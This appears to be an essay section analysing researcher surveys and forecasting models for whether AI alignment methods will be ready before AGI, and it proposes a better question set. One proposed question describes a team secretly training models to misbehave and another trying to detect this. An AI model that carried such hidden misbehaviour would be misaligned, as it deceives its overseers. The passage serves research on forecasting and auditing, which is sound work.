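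The majority of AI researchers who want more safety research is probably reliable too, since removing it would take a 2.6-fold difference in response rates, well above any the organisers measured. The other two majorities are not reliable, because an effect of the size Christiano considered ordinary would be enough to remove them.

Changes over time are often more reliable than the results of any single round, because a bias that stays the same in every round largely cancels out. The share of AI researchers who wanted more safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. Selection could explain the whole increase only if its effect became about 2.2 times as strong between the two rounds. This is possible, because the survey had become better known and the response rate had fallen, but a real change of opinion is more likely.

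The smaller polls cannot be used to estimate what percentage of the field holds an opinion, whatever their response rates, but they can show that some people who know the subject hold it. Bensinger's respondents put the risk from too little research at anywhere from about 2% to 98%. If the respondents at both extremes were sincere, some specialists do disagree that much, even if the sample is not representative.

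## What the answers imply about the chance of success in time

To estimate the chance that adequate alignment methods will be available before AGI arrives, a forecaster needs a range of probabilities for each date and some idea of how one affects the other, not just two best guesses. Suppose a researcher's best guess is 2040 for the methods and 2035 for AGI. She should give the field roughly a 5% chance if she thinks the five-year gap could be off by only about three years either way, but about 40% if it could easily be off by twenty.

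Pollsters have often asked when AGI will arrive but hardly ever when alignment will be solved. The closest thing to a survey on alignment dates seems to be an informal poll in *Safety timelines*, a forum post from Apart Research, an AI safety group. In London in the summer of 2022, fourteen people drew their expected AGI dates on a whiteboard, then tried to do the same for solving alignment. Very few had analysed the alignment question before, and those who gave a date ended up at 2037.

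The post treated 2037 as the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 2027 and 2047. It compared this curve with a 2022 Metaculus forecast for a weak form of AGI and calculated a 58.73% chance that alignment would be solved first. That figure is too precise, since the centre of the curve came from a handful of people and its width was an assumption. The curve also implied a 7% chance that somebody had solved alignment before the poll took place. The result depended on the AGI forecast too. If AGI arrives in 2033, the median year at the 2026 summit, the same curve gives about a 34% chance.

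### A simple timing model

A simpler model uses only the two median dates. It treats both waits as exponential, so each event's chance of happening in the coming year stays the same however long people have already waited. If the median wait for AGI is seven years, AGI has about a 9% chance of arriving in any given year. The model also treats the waits as independent, so learning one date would not help a forecaster predict the other.

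Let *a* be the median wait for alignment and *s* the median wait for AGI. In any short period, the chance of each event is proportional to 1/*a* and 1/*s*. The chance that alignment comes first is its share of the total:

(1/*a*) / (1/*a* + 1/*s*) = *s* / (*a* + *s*).

The typical summit attendee thought AGI was seven years off. On that timeline, a research median of seven years gives a 7/14, or 50%, chance of success in time. A median of 15 years gives 7/22, or about 32%, and one of 30 years gives 7/37, or about 19%.

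| Median wait for AGI | Research median 7 years | Research median 15 years | Research median 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30% | 17% | 9% |
| 7 years | 50% | 32% | 19% |
| 24 years | 77% | 62% | 44% |

The bottom row uses a much later forecast, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The summit used a different definition of AGI, so the two groups may disagree less than their dates suggest. But somebody who expects alignment research to take 15 years would give it a 32% chance of succeeding in time using the summit's date, and 62% using the later one.

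The time research takes may not follow an exponential curve. The curve might fit a problem that needs one lucky insight, which could come next year or in forty years, but a problem that needs many steps in sequence is unlikely to be solved early. Changing this assumption has a limited effect on the result. If research were certain to take exactly 15 years, the chance of success would fall from 32% to 23%, which is the model's probability that AGI takes longer than 15 years. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly seven years and only the research date were uncertain, the chance would be 28%, and it would drop to zero only if both dates were certain.

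The model also assumes that both events eventually happen. A researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment has no solution should multiply the result by 0.8, which lowers 32% to about 25%. Doubts about AGI raise the result instead, because alignment research cannot be late if AGI never arrives. In *Analyze transcripts*, a summary of interviews with AI researchers, 22% of the participants thought humanity would never develop AGI.

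### When AI speeds up both kinds of research

A commenter on *Safety timelines* objected that the two dates were very unlikely to be independent. Apart Research agreed that the dates might interact in many ways and said the calculation was only an illustration.

One reason for the link is that AI systems can help with research. If they help with alignment as well as capabilities, then when AGI comes early, alignment research also speeds up early. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panellists forecast how AI would affect AI research, because some experts believe this effect could lead to an explosion in capabilities.

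Suppose that, from now on, AI makes both capabilities and alignment research five times as fast. Median waits of 7 years for AGI and 15 for alignment shrink to 1.4 and 3, and the chance of success is still 32%. If AI instead makes capabilities research four times as fast but only doubles the speed of alignment research, the chance falls to 19%. If those speed-ups are swapped, it rises to 48%. The chance of success therefore depends on how much AI speeds up each kind of research relative to the other, which is the question of "differential" progress that divided the memo writers at the summit.

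AI systems may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, because developers can usually measure whether a model has become better at programming, while a mistaken alignment result can look like a good one. But training a more capable model takes a lot of computing power no matter how many ideas AI systems produce, and some alignment experiments need little. Nobody has asked alignment researchers to estimate the two speed-ups.

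The dates may also depend on each other for reasons other than help from AI. Some of the researchers in *Analyze transcripts*, for example, expected developers to catch faults by testing systems and adding safeguards. Someone who thinks nobody can build a useful AGI without aligning it first should expect *A* to come shortly before *S*, whatever the year, while someone who thinks the decisive problems will appear only in systems beyond human ability should expect *A* to come after *S*. Both people might give 2040 for each date, even though the first is almost sure of success and the second is almost sure of failure. Governments could also link the dates by delaying AGI because alignment research was behind.

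### What disagreement with the on-track item could mean

In the timing model, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of the expected wait for AGI to the expected wait for adequate alignment methods. If Ana expects AGI in three years and the methods in seven, and Ben expects them in 15 and 35, both should give the field a 30% chance. Both would probably choose "somewhat disagree" when AE Studio asked whether research was on track to solve alignment before AGI.

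Ana and Ben give the same answer on the scale, but they should want different remedies. Suppose all developers paused work on AGI for five years while alignment research continued at the same speed. Ana should see a 39% chance that researchers would finish during the pause and, if they didn't, the original 30% chance afterwards, for a total of about 57%. Ben's total would rise only to about 37%, because five years is a small part of the time he thinks the research needs. He has more reason to want new ideas or many more researchers.

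The essay *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* is pessimistic about the field but not about the problem. It says "We're not on track", but it also calls alignment a solvable problem that researchers can study scientifically as models improve. Someone with this view would have disagreed with AE Studio's item, but so would a researcher who thought alignment was impossible, perhaps more strongly.

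People may also set different standards for "on track". An engineer might say a bridge is on track if she gives it a 70% chance of being ready on opening day, but she would not say so if she gave it a 70% chance of not collapsing. Alignment involves both a schedule and a danger, so a respondent who gives the field a 70% chance of succeeding in time could reasonably agree or disagree that it is on track.

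AE Studio's item on whether AGI would arrive within five years gives some information about *S*. Most respondents did not expect AGI that soon, so the on-track result cannot come mainly from people who thought it was almost here. In the timing model, anyone who gave AGI less than an even chance within five years, and the field less than an even chance of being in time, must also have expected alignment research to take more than five years.

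There is no corresponding maximum, and the item only loosely restricts the AGI date. A respondent who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving within five years and one who gives it a 10% chance would both disagree with the item. In the model, their median waits for AGI are about 7 and 33 years. If both thought alignment research would take 15 years, the first should give it a 31% chance of success and the second 69%, so their answers to the on-track item should fall on opposite sides of the scale.

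The raw answers are public, so anyone could check how many of the respondents who doubted the field expected AGI within five years. If most did not, more of them probably resemble Ben than Ana. But no analysis of these answers can recover the research dates, because AE Studio did not ask for them.

### Solving, partly solving and trying again

A forecast of when researchers will solve alignment has no clear meaning unless it defines "solved". *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* lists six problems under the word "alignment". If researchers had a 50% chance of solving each by 2040, independently of the rest, they would have about a 98% chance of solving at least one and under a 2% chance of solving all six. Progress on one problem would probably help with the others, so the real gap between these two chances is smaller, but it could still be larger than most disagreements about how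 fast the field is moving.

A pollster might make success checkable by using the test proposed in the forum post *Safety timelines*, in which a panel of 15 recognised experts judges each proposed solution. A solution would pass if the panel's average confidence that it would make powerful AI increase human flourishing, without hostile interference, reached a set threshold. The post suggests 75%, 85% or 95%. The judges could still be wrong, and a correct solution that took ten years to convince them would be counted as ten years late.

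*Competition*, in which readers try to predict the views of the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, has an even more exact question about when a majority of AGI researchers will agree with safety concerns. Shah imagines talking to every top AI researcher each year and recording whether their work relates to AGI, whether they broadly understand the safety community's main concerns, and whether they think at least one concern is unsolved and must be solved before anyone builds superintelligent AGI. The measure is the share of AGI researchers for whom all three answers are yes. It would not work as a measure of success, because a low share could mean either that researchers had solved every problem or that nobody had ever taken the problems seriously.

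Vague wording can also make people refuse to answer. Before CaML opened its second round of polls, a forum user called Vasco told the organisers that he wanted to take part but didn't know how. He asked whether the statement that benchmarks will become useless meant 90% or 99.9% of benchmarks, when this would happen, and how useless they had to be. Depending on the definition, he could regard AGI as already achieved or as never achievable. His answers could have ranged from strong disagreement to strong agreement, so he planned to put very little weight on the results. Another participant reported changing an answer considerably after learning from a comment what the organisers had meant.

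Vasco recommended making each statement clear enough for Metaculus to publish, and acknowledged that fewer people would then take part. CaML accepted that there may be a trade-off between clarity and accessibility. The same objection applies to AE Studio's on-track item, which left its terms undefined.

Partial success requires a different calculation, since incomplete methods might still prevent some catastrophes. *Safety timelines* assumed that a solution would have a 90% chance of leading to human flourishing, and used this to adjust the average P(doom) of 24 people, 28.73%. Combining these figures with the post's 58.73% chance of a timely solution would lower the risk to about 14%. However, most of those people had presumably already considered that someone might solve alignment, so the adjustment counts the benefit twice. Paul Christiano's entry on the list avoids this problem by giving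 the risk from a narrow form of misalignment both with no AI safety work (10%) and with 20,000 people working on it (5%). A survey that asked for both figures would measure the value of AI safety research even if the research never produced a complete solution.

The chance of success also depends on how much time developers have to learn from failures. According to Transformer, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others still fear there will not be enough time before AGI. In the timing model, the chance of success is 32% when the medians are 7 years for AGI and 15 for alignment. With no change in opinion about how hard alignment is, it rises to 46% if people have another five years after AGI arrives before any damage becomes permanent, and falls to 26% if companies need the methods two years before AGI so that they can build them in.

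### Two ways to question a panel

The missing numbers will have to come from people's judgement, and two recent projects show how to collect it more carefully than a single Likert item allows. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasoning and can change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts (79%) completed all of them.

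For each risk they knew about, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses over five years. After each round, Saeri and colleagues gave everyone histograms of the ratings and the anonymous reasons for them. This feedback can clear up disagreements that come from misunderstandings, such as two people reading a definition differently, and can reveal real ones. The experts still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe.

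The experts answered once for business as usual and once for a world in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For AI misalignment, the average chance of catastrophe fell from about 17% to 9%. Comparing these two scenarios is close to the comparison Christiano made, but the drop does not measure the value of alignment research, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the efforts short. One expert may have imagined better alignment methods and another stricter regulation. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, but they suggest that a further Delphi study could.

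The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting. LEAP's length gives it two advantages over a single Delphi study. The Institute can repeat a question to see how opinions change, as it did in 2026 with a question from the previous summer about AI's effect on society by 2040. It can also find out who was right and give those people's other forecasts more weight. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting.

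Scoring forecasts can distort the questions, though. In one LEAP question, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average prediction for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected.

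A panellist's prediction of the vote can differ considerably from her own forecast. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. Her best prediction of its share of the vote is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20%, or 27%, almost three times her own forecast. The Institute had good reason to ask about the vote, because people may disagree in 2030 about which description came true, but anyone can count votes. It should also have asked for each panellist's own probability, since some respondents probably gave that anyway.

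A survey on alignment could easily repeat this mistake by asking what share of researchers will consider alignment solved in 2035. The forecasts could be scored, but a researcher who expected alignment to remain unsolved and her colleagues to become complacent would give a high number.

### A question set that would give an estimate

The following draft combines the best features of both projects. In it, AGI means AI that can do more than 90% of the computer-based jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people. Methods are adequate if they would let developers build AGI with less than a 1% chance of a catastrophe caused by goals the developers did not intend. Respondents answer for the world they expect, including any regulation or pause.

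1. Distribute 100 points over the periods in which AGI might arrive: before 2030, 2030–34, 2035–44, 2045 or later, and never.
2. For each period, suppose AGI arrives then. What is the chance that adequate methods already exist?
3. By what year is there a 25%, a 50% and a 75% chance that adequate methods exist, whether or not AGI has arrived? "Never" is a possible answer.
4. If AGI arrives first, what is the chance that researchers complete adequate methods before a permanent catastrophe?
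5. Suppose developers paused work on AGI for five years, starting now, while alignment research continued. What would be the chance that adequate methods exist before AGI?
6. One team secretly trains ten models to misbehave. What is the chance that, by the end of 2027, an independent team can identify the misbehaviour in at least nine of them?

Answers to the first two questions give the chance of success without assuming the dates are independent. If a respondent expects AI to do much of the alignment research just before AGI, she can account for that in her answer for each period. A hypothetical respondent might answer as follows.

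| AGI arrives | Chance of this | Chance that methods exist by then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2030–34 | 35% | 25% | 8.75% |
| 2035–44 | 20% | 45% | 9% |
| 2045 or later | 15% | 65% | 9.75% |
| Never | 5% | – | – |

The products add up to 30%. She also gives a 65% chance that AGI arrives before the methods and a 5% chance that it never arrives. If she answers 40% to question 4, her answers imply a further 26% chance (0.65 × 0.40) that researchers finish late but before a permanent catastrophe. A reader who cares about the original deadline can use 30%, and one who thinks developers will have time to learn from failures can use the combined 56%.

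Question 3 gives the time to success, which may be far later than AGI. Half the respondents should give probabilities for fixed years instead, because AI researchers have given quite different AGI dates depending on the question format. Question 5 separates people like Ana from people like Ben. Question 6 is narrow, but it could be scored within about a year, and the organisers could then check whether the better forecasters were more hopeful about alignment.

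People would still argue about the definitions. Nobody could directly observe a catastrophe risk of less than 1%, so respondents would be predicting something that later judges might dispute. A Delphi format would help, since participants could explain after the first round how they had understood the terms. It would also take more of their time, and Vasco's warning about participation applies.

Repeating question 3 every year could be as informative as asking it once. If the median date is 2041 in both the 2026 and 2031 surveys, researchers think the field is advancing about as fast as they had expected. If it has moved to 2046 by the 2031 survey, they believe that the solution is still 15 years away and that five years of work have brought it no closer.
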